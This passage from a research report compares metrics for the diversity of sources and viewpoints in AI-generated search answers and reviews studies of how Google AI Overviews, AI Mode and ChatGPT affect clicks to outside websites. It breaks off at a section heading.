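The elements of a results page are the excerpts under its links, and the elements of an AI Overview are its sentences or bullet points. This makes the comparison uneven, because ten excerpts come from ten writers working independently, while the sentences of an AI Overview belong to one text that is meant to be coherent. A well-organised paragraph could score lower than a disconnected set of excerpts even if it contained more separate points.

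Aral and colleagues tested part of this objection. They ran a quarter of their sample through software that rewrote every excerpt and AI sentence in the same way, and the gap between the two grew. The gap also remained when they changed the embedding model. So uniform style doesn't explain their result, though rewriting each sentence can't remove the coherence of the paragraph it came from.

Style can distort measures of range that use embeddings. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats embeddings as a mixture of meaning and style, and uses several similarity measures, chosen in advance, so that no single one would decide the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) shows how much the choice of embedding model can matter. It compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model built for meaning, the average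 distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With one built for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. Depending on the embedding model, the same essays can show AI writing to be about as diverse as human writing or far more uniform.

Even with the same embeddings, the choice of formula affects the result. The Vendi score, a kind of effective number that discounts texts for being similar, showed a small gap in meaning between the human essays (89.0) and the AI essays (83.8), while the average distance had shown almost none. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), which compares 21 such measures, recommends choosing an embedding model to suit the kind of diversity being measured. It also found that some results changed when one meaning-based model was replaced with another.

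Van Dam raises a more basic objection to any measure built from pairs. Suppose three articles about nuclear power each make three arguments. In one set, all three articles share the same argument, so there are seven different arguments. In another set, each pair of articles shares a different argument, so there are six. Every pair in both sets has a Jaccard overlap of 1/5, so an average over pairs gives both sets the same score. Dividing the effective number of arguments in the whole set by the three in each article gives 2.08 for the first set and 1.89 for the second. The difference is modest here, but averages over pairs always lose the distinction between one argument shared by all the articles and different arguments shared by each pair.

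Distance in meaning doesn't measure disagreement. "Nuclear power is safe" and "nuclear power is unsafe" share a topic and most of their words, so many embedding models place them close together. Those models would place a sentence about uranium mining further from both, although it expresses neither view.

### Which positions an answer takes

To measure view range directly, someone has to decide which positions exist and sort the text into them. If qₖ is the share of statements in favour of position k, the entropy over positions is

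H = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

Dividing H by ln K, where K is the number of positions on the list, gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer makes ten statements. Five say that nuclear power is safe, three say that it isn't, and two say that it depends on the reactor. H is 1.03 and the score is 0.94. If eight say that it's safe and each of the other positions has one statement, H is 0.64 and the score is 0.58. The score would be the same if the eight said that it isn't safe, so entropy measures how one-sided an answer is but not which side it favors.

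The measured range of views depends on the list of positions used to sort them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) had a language model sort answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". That works for simple questions, but someone who would keep old reactors running and build no new ones doesn't fit well under any of the four. Splitting "no" into "too dangerous" and "too expensive" would change the entropy of an answer even though its text stayed the same.

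*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measures diversity without a fixed list. It breaks answers into separate claims, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates N₁ over the groups. By this measure, the diversity of language model output has generally been rising over time, which is some evidence against the knowledge collapse that Peterson modelled. But the method measures the range of claims, not the range of positions. The dates of the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents count as two claims even though nobody disputes them, and a false date would count as a third.

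A high score can also come from noise. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that high entropy may reflect unsupported uncertainty instead of real disagreement. They add that a concentrated set of answers may be right where people largely agree.

### The problem of false balance

False balance means presenting positions as equally well supported when they aren't. Scoring answers by entropy encourages it, because equal shares always get the top score. A chatbot asked whether vaccines cause autism would get the top score for giving half its answer to each side.

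Research on news recommenders has dealt with this more openly than most work on chatbots. It deals with exposure diversity, the range of content that people actually meet as distinct from the range that exists. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, propose a measure called Representation, which compares the opinions in a person's recommendations with a target:

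Representation = Σ p(o) ln [p(o) / q(o)]

Here p(o) is the target share of opinion o, and q(o) is its share in the recommendations. The score is 0 when the two match and rises as they diverge. The target depends on what the publisher thinks news is for. Publishers who want to reflect society would give each opinion its existing share. Those who want readers to deliberate would give all opinions equal shares. Those who want to challenge existing power would invert the shares, so the rarest opinions get the most space.

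Suppose 80% of the available articles support a new reactor and 20% oppose it. The same two sets of recommendations get very different scores:

| Target | Recommendations split 80/20 | Recommendations split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (80/20) | 0 | 0.19 |
| Equal (50/50) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Inverted (20/80) | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Each set meets one standard perfectly but falls short on the others. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that media companies should choose the standard themselves. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses a later version of these measures, also notes that the scores are not inherently "good" or "bad". A study that reports only that an assistant is "more balanced" has chosen a standard without stating it.

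None of the three targets depends on evidence. The proportional target comes closest to matching the evidence when most publishers are right, but it fails badly when they are wrong. For a factual question, the sensible target is the state of the evidence, which someone has to assess before scoring starts. For a question about values, such as whether a city should have more car-free streets, equal or proportional shares are easier to defend. "Is nuclear power safe?" is partly a factual question and partly one about values, since deaths per unit of electricity are a matter of record but how much weight to give a rare disaster is a value judgment. A careful study would score those parts separately.

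A balanced total can also hide imbalance in what each person reads. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences matches the overall 50/50 split exactly but is badly wrong about both groups. Similarly, if half of all users get answers that are 80% in favour of nuclear power and half get answers that are 80% against, the pooled record looks even, even though nobody has read a balanced answer.

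Vrijenhoek and colleagues have a separate measure for differences between users, called Fragmentation. It compares two people's lists of news stories from the top down, with less weight at each step. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Three of the four theories of democracy in the paper favour a low score, because citizens need some shared topics to argue about. This complicates the worry about collective range, because the same overlap can look like homogenization to one researcher and a healthy public sphere to another. Shared topics and a wide range of views are compatible if people read about the same events from different perspectives, so a study should measure topics and viewpoints separately.

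Order matters too. If ten results split evenly between two sides but one side has the top five places, users who stop after three see only that side. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) adapts measures from research on whether rankings push a disadvantaged group down the list, treating each viewpoint as a group. The measures reliably detected diversity in simulated rankings. For AI answers, most of the measures above give equal weight to a viewpoint in the opening sentence and one in a clause near the end.

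### Whether an answer covers the reasonable positions

The Overton window is the range of positions that people in a society treat as acceptable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Popular mistakes can meet the second condition, so false balance is a risk here as well.

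Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. For a question x with a set W of reasonable viewpoints, and a model M,

Coverage(M, x) = (number of viewpoints in W that the answer represents) / |W|

The model's overall score is its average coverage over all questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the most popular, with 61% support, and a mixed position with about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33, unweighted and about 0.66 weighted. Omitting a rare view lowers the unweighted score as much as omitting a common one, but it lowers the weighted score only slightly.

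The study avoided writing its own list of positions. It recruited 1,208 people who roughly matched the US population, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. For each question, they:

1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. read answers from eight language models and rated how well each represented that view, from 1 to 5;
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented").

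The eight models averaged 0.39, where 1 means that every viewpoint was covered. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, but the method can be reused.

The score measures whether people feel represented, not whether an answer states their view. An answer that gave six groups a fair paragraph each might earn a 3 from all of them and score 0, while one that only a single group rated highly would score 1/6. The results show signs of this problem. In the weighted version, a hypothetical model that covered only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight real models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups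 may be noisier, because people with the same opinion don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

Coverage is also different from neutrality. On 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be those that people in an earlier study had judged more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance. The distinction still makes sense, because an inoffensive centrist paragraph can leave out most of the positions.

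Other benchmarks build the reference set differently. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's own written responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* estimates the space that human responses occupy, without preset groups or opinions, to find the parts that models leave empty. Both results depend on whom the researchers asked, since a view that is ordinary in Japan may never come up in an American sample.

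A single answer can cover more views even as answers become more alike. A language model tends to give scattered replies before companies train it to be helpful, and more similar ones afterward. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, much of this apparent loss of diversity comes from dropping irrelevant or unhelpful material and combining several of the earlier replies into one longer answer. A study that only compared answers with each other would report narrowing, even though each reader now gets more views than before.

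### What each measure can detect

The table assumes a suitable comparison without the AI answer.

| Measure | Narrowing it can detect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Count of distinct domains | Source range, individual or collective | The number of links a product shows; many sites with one story |
| Effective number of sources (N₁, N₂) | Source range, including dominance by a few sites | Low-quality sites raise it; it takes no account of views |
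| Gini index | Uneven attention across sources | It can rise when new sources appear |
| Jaccard overlap between a results page and an AI answer | None by itself, only a change of sources | Lists of different lengths |
| Jaccard overlap between users | Collective source range | Shared pages may contain many views |
| Average embedding distance within an answer | Variety of content for one reader | Style, coherence and changes of topic |
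| Average embedding distance between people's texts | Collective range, including homogenization | Style; averages over pairs hide shared ideas |
| Entropy over positions | View range, individual or collective | The list of positions; equal shares always score best |
| Representation | View range relative to a stated target | The choice of target |
| Overton coverage | View range within an answer | Whom researchers asked; feeling represented differs from being mentioned |

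## Do people open fewer sources when an AI answer appears?

Google answered some questions on its results page long before it used a language model to write the answers. A featured snippet, for example, is a passage that Google copies from one web page and puts above the links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which such features reduced clicks and captured people's attention. An AI Overview is longer and draws on several pages, so it very likely has some effect too. Whether it narrows the range of sources people consult depends on how many visits they give up and whether those visits would have taken them to different sources.

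### Browsing records from 900 Americans

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the pages that 900 consenting US adults visited in March 2025, which included 68,879 different Google searches. In April it ran each search again to check for an AI Overview and found one for 18% of them.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the AI Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

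We can't conclude from these figures that AI Overviews caused the difference, because the two sets of searches were different to begin with. Google produced an AI Overview for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many feet there are in a mile may stop at the results page with or without an AI Overview, whereas someone who types "youtube" is going to click. Chapekis and colleagues at Pew later controlled for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The gap remained, though it was smaller for longer queries. They still say they can't make causal claims from observational data.

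Pew also collected the results pages weeks after people had searched, and Google's results change. If someone clicked a link in March that had vanished from the page by April, Pew would have recorded the person as leaving Google for some other site. This probably makes both click rates too low. According to PPC Land, Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

### An experiment that hid the AI Overviews

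The way to deal with different searches is to take the same kind of search and hide the AI Overview from some people at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this without Google's help. They recruited 1,065 people in the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone used Chrome on a desktop computer, had Google as their main search engine, and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. The extension also assigned each person to one of three groups:

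- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, whenever they searched.

The extension could detect when Google had produced an AI Overview, even when it hid the Overview. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the first two groups using only searches that triggered one. The remaining searches served as a placebo test. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so a large difference between the groups there would have meant something was wrong with the experiment.

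| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

In a zero-click search, the user opens no outside page. The differences in the placebo searches are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the other searches are far too large. Clicks on adverts didn't change.

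These numbers are from the April 2026 version of the paper. In the June revision, which PPC Land describes, the figures are 0.37 and 0.62 clicks per search, with 73% and 54% of searches ending without a click. Agarwal and Sen now estimate that clicks fell by 39.8%.

People also quote the result as a rise of 60% or more in clicks when AI Overviews disappear. This is the same gap, but the percentage is larger because it's measured from the lower number of clicks with AI Overviews. In the April figures, the gap of 0.23 clicks is 38% of the 0.61 clicks without AI Overviews and 61% of the 0.38 clicks with them. In the June version, 39.8% fewer clicks with AI Overviews is the same as about 66% more without them.

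The table also helps settle the doubt about Pew's comparison. When AI Overviews were hidden, people clicked an average of 0.61 times on searches that would have triggered one and 0.66 times on the others. That difference is small, so the kind of question explains little of the gap in clicks between searches with and without AI Overviews, at least in this sample. It may have explained more in Pew's data, because Google was then producing AI Overviews for a smaller and probably more selective set of searches.

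Almost the whole effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search with the AI Overview and 0.60 without it. When the AI Overview was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Moving AI Overviews down might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put them lower for searches where people want a website anyway.

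According to PPC Land, the effect was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample. Agarwal and Sen couldn't distinguish it from zero for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, though they had less data on those. The effect was larger among people over 37 and among those who had said at the start that they were comfortable with AI tools.

Two weeks is short, and people might learn to scroll past AI Overviews. A little evidence on this comes from Sen's interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Sen said that about 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks, and that the researchers then swapped the groups, hiding AI Overviews from people who had been seeing them and restoring them for the others. The results were much the same.

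### Satisfaction, and the people who left AI Mode

People who lost AI Overviews didn't miss them, which is surprising if the Overviews had been saving them 40% of their clicks. In a survey at the end of the experiment, both groups rated their overall satisfaction with Google an average of 4.0 out of 5, and their ratings for the quality of information and ease of finding it were similarly close. More than 95% of each group hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

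Agarwal was cautious about this result in the interview with Seufert. The survey asked people to look back over two weeks, and they are unlikely to remember saving ten seconds on one search. AI Overviews could therefore make many searches slightly easier without affecting the scores.

However, the survey could detect larger differences. People in AI Mode rated their overall satisfaction at 2.9. Many others in that group had already left the experiment, and some had installed other extensions to get Google's plain list of links back. Those who remained presumably minded AI Mode least, so the whole group's true score would probably be lower.

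The same dropout makes the click figures for AI Mode hard to use. Participants who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for people using Google as usual, and 70% of their conversations led to no click. Agarwal and Sen count a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contains, so clicks per question must be lower than 0.36. But people who like opening websites may have been more likely to drop out, which would make these figures too low. Agarwal and Sen call the results exploratory, which seems right.

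### What this does to total traffic

The 40% drop in outside clicks applies only to searches that trigger an AI Overview. In the experiment, 42 of every 100 searches triggered one. Without AI Overviews, those 42 searches would lead to 42 × 0.61 = 25.6 outside clicks. With them, they would lead to 42 × 0.38 = 16.0. The other 58 searches lead to about 36.5 clicks either way, so the total for all 100 searches falls from 62.1 to 52.5, or by about 15%.

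Averaging all searches in each group gives a somewhat larger difference of 19%, with 0.52 clicks for people who saw AI Overviews and 0.64 for those who didn't. But some of that difference comes from the placebo searches, where the extension did nothing. Over the two weeks, people who saw AI Overviews made about 51 outside clicks each and people who didn't made about 60, so the first group again made roughly 15% fewer.

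Counting clicks per person also accounts for the possibility that AI Overviews might make up for lost clicks by encouraging people to search more, because the totals include clicks from any extra searches. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase in searching, but their estimate is imprecise. People without AI Overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the other group's 98, with a margin of error of about 17 either way, so the result can't rule out a fair amount of extra searching.

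The 15% figure is for January 2026 and will change with the share of searches that trigger an AI Overview. If that share were 60% and the effect on each search stayed the same, total clicks would fall by about 22%. The average effect might shrink, though, because the added searches would have to include more of the ones people use to reach a particular site, where AI Overviews seem to make little difference.

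### From fewer clicks to fewer sources

These findings don't yet measure narrowing, because people can make fewer visits without using fewer sources. Someone who visits Wikipedia seven times in a fortnight instead of twelve has read fewer articles but used the same number of websites. If the five lost visits were instead spread across five small sites, that person may have lost five sources.

Counting the different sites people opened would answer this question. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan registered before the experiment, lists clicks, time, scrolling, bounce rates and survey answers as outcomes, but not the number of distinct sites. The published results are also about clicks. Since the extension recorded every address participants visited, Agarwal and Sen could still count the distinct sites.

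The study's other figures limit how large the loss could be. In the 20 days before the experiment, participants had visited just over 200 different domains on average. Hiding AI Overviews added about 9 outside clicks per person in two weeks. Even if each of those clicks had led to a site the person would not otherwise have visited, the total number of sites would have changed by only a few per cent. But most of the 200 domains were probably shops, banks, email and the like, while the lost visits came mainly from searches for information. Among the sites people use to find things out, the percentage loss could be several times larger.

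When the AI Overview was at the top, the first three ordinary results accounted for about four fifths of the lost clicks on ranked links. Clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 on the first result, from 0.09 to 0.04 on the second, and from 0.05 to 0.02 on the third. Top results are often big, familiar sites; in Pew's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit alone supplied 17% of the links in ordinary results. People will visit such sites again anyway, so the loss of variety may well be smaller than the loss of traffic.

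AI Overviews also roughly halved clicks on less obvious sources, those ranked fourth or lower, from about 0.08 per search to 0.04. Clicks on higher-ranked results fell by about the same proportion.

The table also lets us calculate how many pages people opened when they opened any. With AI Overviews hidden, 46% of the affected searches led to at least one outside click, and there were 0.61 clicks per search, or about 1.3 for each search that led to any. With AI Overviews shown, the figures were 28% and 0.38, or about 1.4 clicks for each search that led to any. So people who still click open about as many pages as before, and nearly all the difference is in whether they open anything. An AI Overview typically replaces the single page a person would have read, and hardly ever a comparison of several sources.

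In a large share of searches where people used to open one page, they now open none, but a single page already gave them a narrow range of sources and views. People who read the AI summary may encounter more or fewer views than people who read one page in full, depending on what the summary contains.

Links inside the AI Overview do little to make up for the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen found that they brought only about 8% of clicks, which agrees quite well with Pew's data. In Pew's study, people clicked a link inside the AI Overview on 1% of visits to results pages and clicked any link on about 9%, so those inside the AI Overview received about one click in nine. Sen described the 8% in the interview as much higher than Pew's 1%, but Pew's figure is a share of visits, not clicks.

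### Google's argument about quality

Google says AI Overviews mostly remove low-value visits. If so, the remaining visits should look better on average, and with 40% of clicks gone, the improvement should be easy to see. For example, if four in ten visits used to be quick and pointless, and AI Overviews eliminated exactly those, no quick visits would be left.

According to PPC Land, the revised paper compares people who saw AI Overviews with people who didn't on how often they used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else there (a "bounce"), and how long they spent on the page. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups. The visits that AI Overviews eliminated seem to have been ones where people would have been about as engaged as in the visits that remained.

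Google may mean something else by quality. Sen suggested to Seufert that it could be looking at purchases, which the extension couldn't track, or at groups of users too small to study in a sample of a thousand. Google has the data to show this but hasn't published it, so for now the bounce rates are better evidence than Google's claim.

Google also disputes the size of the loss. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in 2025 that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to the trade publication Digiday. Reid and the experiment could both be right, because growth in the number of searches can hide a 15% loss when total traffic is compared year on year.

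Even a short visit to a source can widen someone's view. For example, ten seconds on an environmental group's page is enough to learn that it disagrees with the industry association.

### Half a million Wikipedia articles

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, made use of Google's introduction of AI Overviews in some places before others. They compared visits from search engines to about half a million Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German, before and after May 2024, when AI Overviews became a standard part of Google in the US. Visits to the English versions fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones, and a similar comparison with French gave a fall of 4.82%. Together the estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month to English Wikipedia.

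The 5% and 40% results are compatible because the Wikipedia figure covers all visits from search engines to English articles, including visits by readers outside the US and visits after searches with no AI Overview. If about 18% of searches triggered an Overview, as in Pew's data, and each of those lost 40% of its clicks, visits would fall by around 7% even if every reader were in the US.

This method is weaker than a randomised experiment because it assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that they could still rule out zero effect if the two languages drifted apart for other reasons after the launch, but only by up to 40% of the largest change in the gap between them beforehand (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger fall, 16.5%, but it covered a shorter period and a very different readership,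 and they treat it only as support for the direction of the effect.

Wikipedia is among the sites that AI answers cite most, so the study is good evidence that a citation doesn't make up for a lost visit. But it is poor evidence that people consult a narrower range of sources, because Wikipedia is the web's default reference site, and people who visit it less often may spread their remaining visits more evenly than before.

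### A newspaper where people searched more

In one large experiment, readers with AI answers opened slightly more articles than readers without them. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a test that *The Washington Post* ran on its website in October and November 2024. Of the 37,561 readers who used the site's search box, 26,639 got the usual list of articles, and 10,922 got the same list below an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles.

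Readers with AI answers opened 18.9% fewer articles per search (0.81, down from 1.00), but they searched 29% more often, so each of them opened 4.9% more articles in total. They followed 22% of their searches directly with another search, compared with 10% for readers without AI answers, and spent 74 seconds on each search rather than 60. About 14% of their searches led straight to an article that the answer cited, a far higher rate than for Google's citations.

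One likely reason people searched more here, but not on Google, is that the *Post*'s readers could search elsewhere. Someone who gets poor results from a newspaper's search box can give up and ask Google, while a useful answer keeps them on the site for another question. The records cover only the *Post*'s website, so the extra articles people opened there may have replaced articles in other newspapers. Lee and colleagues make the related point that extra searching on Google or Perplexity could benefit those services without bringing publishers more readers.

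Unlike the other studies, this one measures range directly. Lee and colleagues sorted the archive into 58 topics and calculated the effective number of topics with the formula for N₁. For the articles each reader opened, this number was 4.58 with ordinary search and 4.61 with AI answers, which is no real change. Counting the AI answers as reading too raises the AI figure to 5.55. For all readers pooled, the number rises from 44.4 with ordinary search to 45.3 with AI answers, or to 46.4 if the answers themselves are counted.

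Readers also had more topics in common. The share who saw at least one article or answer about the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%, entirely because of the AI answers. Yet the range of topics grew both for each person and for the group, so shared answers do not necessarily narrow the topics a group sees.

The measured effect of AI answers depends largely on whether an answer counts as much as an article. Lee and colleagues report that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, but that figure counts a short summary the same as a full news story. Counted in words, the increase is 14%, and almost half of it comes from opened articles. The AI answers added 126 words per reader, compared with about 1,800 words in the articles the same readers opened. Lee and colleagues also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, so a cited article on a second topic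 would widen the measured range even if the answer barely used it. When they repeated the analysis with the answers' own text, they found even larger increases.

Measuring topics doesn't capture the range of sources or views either, because every article came from one newspaper and two articles that take opposite sides on immigration count as one topic. Assignment was also less consistent than in the Google experiment. The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before they searched, although adjusting for this left the results much the same.

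### What ChatGPT users open

Chatbot users have no list of links underneath the answer, so they would be expected to open fewer sources. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, examined the desktop browsing of several hundred thousand US households between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to an outside website followed 31.1% of Google searches but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside website from it in the ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google.

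Much of this has nothing to do with narrowing. People use ChatGPT to write emails and fix code, which never required a source, and many answers involved no web search. The gap remained when Shi and colleagues compared the same household's use of both services, and when they accounted for the kinds of sites people were visiting around the same time, although they couldn't see what anyone had asked.

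A better test is whether people use search engines less once they have ChatGPT. After households began using ChatGPT regularly, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for a few weeks, then fell to about 39% below the earlier average after about five months. ChatGPT may not be the cause, because households choose when to start using it, and a new job or course could both prompt them to start and change how much they search. For firmer evidence, Shi and colleagues examined what happened when OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to people without an account on 5 February 2025. They found no clear change in search engine use overall. Households that had searched relatively little cut their searches by about a third, while those that had searched a lot did not.

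Reference works, academic publishers and software tools get a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google, while social media and sites funded by advertising get a smaller share. Across all households, visits from ChatGPT were also much less concentrated on a few sites. Shi and colleagues' figures imply an effective number (N₂) of roughly 180 sites for ChatGPT and 50 for Google. Some of that difference is probably due to people typing "amazon" or "reddit" into Google just to reach those sites.

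Within individual households that made at least five visits from each service in the same week, visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated on a few sites than visits from Google. Each household seems to follow ChatGPT's links to a different small set of sites, which would explain why the pooled figures look varied.

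## Do AI answers draw on fewer sources than a results page?

Google's AI Overviews cite about as many pages as the ordinary list of results, but mostly different ones. Chatbot answers vary far more, from no links to dozens, and the same chatbot can change a great deal within a year. Researchers disagree about whether AI answers draw on a narrower range of sources, largely because they compare them with search results in different ways.

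Six audits put the same queries to AI systems and to an ordinary search engine. Aral and colleagues concluded that AI search is narrower. Kirsten and colleagues concluded that it consults a broader set of sources, and so did Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. The other three mainly found that the sources are different. They are by Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, and, for medical questions, by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*

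| Audit | Queries | Comparison | Date | Main result on range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372, mostly questions | AI Overviews and Google's first page, in up to 243 countries | Autumn 2024; August to November 2025 | Less varied text, fewer links to little-visited sites |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 on general topics, politics, science and shopping | Five AI systems and Google's top 10 and top 100 | September 2025 | Less popular sites, similar coverage of topics |
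| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936, mostly on trending topics | Six AI products and the first pages of Google and Bing | Topics from July and August 2025 | Fewer links per answer, but many domains that search engines didn't show |
| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500, from shopping to debates | AI Overviews, Gemini and Google's first page | 7–8 December 2025 | Similar numbers of links, little overlap |
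| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 requests to rank consumer products | Four AI systems and Google's top 10 | Published in 2026 | Domain overlap of 4% to 15% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | AI Overviews and Google's top 5 | 16–18 September 2026 | AI Overviews cited 44% of the top 5 |

### Less varied text, but similar topics

Aral and colleagues' main evidence for narrowing is that AI Overviews had lower response variety than ordinary results in every subject category. Response variety is the average distance in meaning between the pieces of text on display. With 2.8 million results, the study can detect even a tiny difference, so whether the measure allows a fair comparison between the two formats matters more than whether the difference is statistically significant.

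Measuring variety by the distance between pieces of text probably favours the results page. The sentences of an AI Overview belong to one coherent text, while some excerpts on a results page include a date, a company's name or half a sentence about something else, all of which add distance. Vague queries add more. For "when is a gene", one of the malformed queries that Kirsten and colleagues used, a results page can show results for several possible meanings. It would then score as more varied even though the person wanted only one of them.

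The gap remained when Aral and colleagues tested paraphrased text and when they used a newer, much larger embedding model, but neither check shows whether any single text, whoever wrote it, would score lower than ten excerpts. They also collected featured snippets, and scoring those sentence by sentence could show how much of the gap comes from comparing one text with many.

Kirsten and colleagues avoided this problem by counting concepts. For each query, they used a language model to identify the main concepts in the search results and AI answers, then calculated the share that each system covered. Ordinary results covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. This analysis used only the titles and excerpts of the results. The full pages covered more concepts but also added material less relevant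 to the query.

The two findings are compatible, because a coherent text can score low on response variety even when it covers many topics. The concept count is a better measure of whether readers see fewer topics, although it relies on a language model's judgment of what counts as a concept. By this count, ordinary results did better on the queries where the systems agreed least, typically covering 67% of the concepts, compared with 55% for AI Overviews. Most of these queries were vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?", and an AI answer tends to cover only one interpretation where a results page includes several.

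A results page may also show more disagreement than an AI answer. For a set of yes-or-no questions, Kirsten and colleagues classified each AI answer and each of the top ten results as "yes", "no" or mixed. All ten results fell into the same class for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems gave one answer each time, and 55% of these answers were "yes", 19% were "no" and 26% were mixed. Some of the disagreement on results pages has no value, because some questions have only one correct answer, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. An excerpt that doesn't address the question could also be classified differently from the others without expressing another view. A mixed AI answer may explain both sides better than ten separate excerpts do.

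### Do AI answers favour big websites?

The audits contradict each other more directly on whether AI answers favor popular sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 busiest sites and less often to smaller ones. Kirsten and colleagues found the opposite. In their data, 34% of the domains in AI Overviews were among the top 1,000, compared with 38% in ordinary results, and 85% were among the top million, compared with 89%. Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to use popular websites.

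One possible reason is that the studies used different ranking lists. Aral and colleagues used a list from the network company Cisco, which ranks domains by how often devices on its network look up their addresses, rather than by how often people choose to visit them. Kirsten and colleagues used Tranco, a popularity ranking common in academic research.

Aral and colleagues' own figures are also hard to interpret. They treated any domain missing from Cisco's top million as little visited. Such domains made up 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews and 21.2% of those in ordinary results, which seems to contradict their conclusion. The figures and the conclusion can both be true if the percentages count each domain once. AI Overviews could then cite many obscure sites once each and the same big sites repeatedly, so a typical answer would have fewer little-visited sites even though the whole collection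 has a slightly higher share of them. If the percentages count every link, the contradiction remains.

The choice of search engine for comparison can also reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues concluded that every AI product except ChatGPT tends to cite less popular domains than search engines do. They report the median Tranco rank of each product's cited domains, with lower numbers for more popular sites. The median was 746 for Google and 2,412 for Bing. It was 713 for ChatGPT, 1,362 for Perplexity, 1,809 for Google's AI Mode, and between about 2,500 and 3,900 for Grok, Gemini and Copilot. By this measure, Perplexity and AI Mode cited less popular sites than Google but more popular ones than Bing.

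Most evidence suggests that AI answers draw on less popular sites slightly more often than Google's ordinary results do. The gap in Kirsten and colleagues' data is only about four percentage points, which is too small to support a claim that AI search has greatly helped or harmed small sites.

### Similar numbers of pages, little overlap

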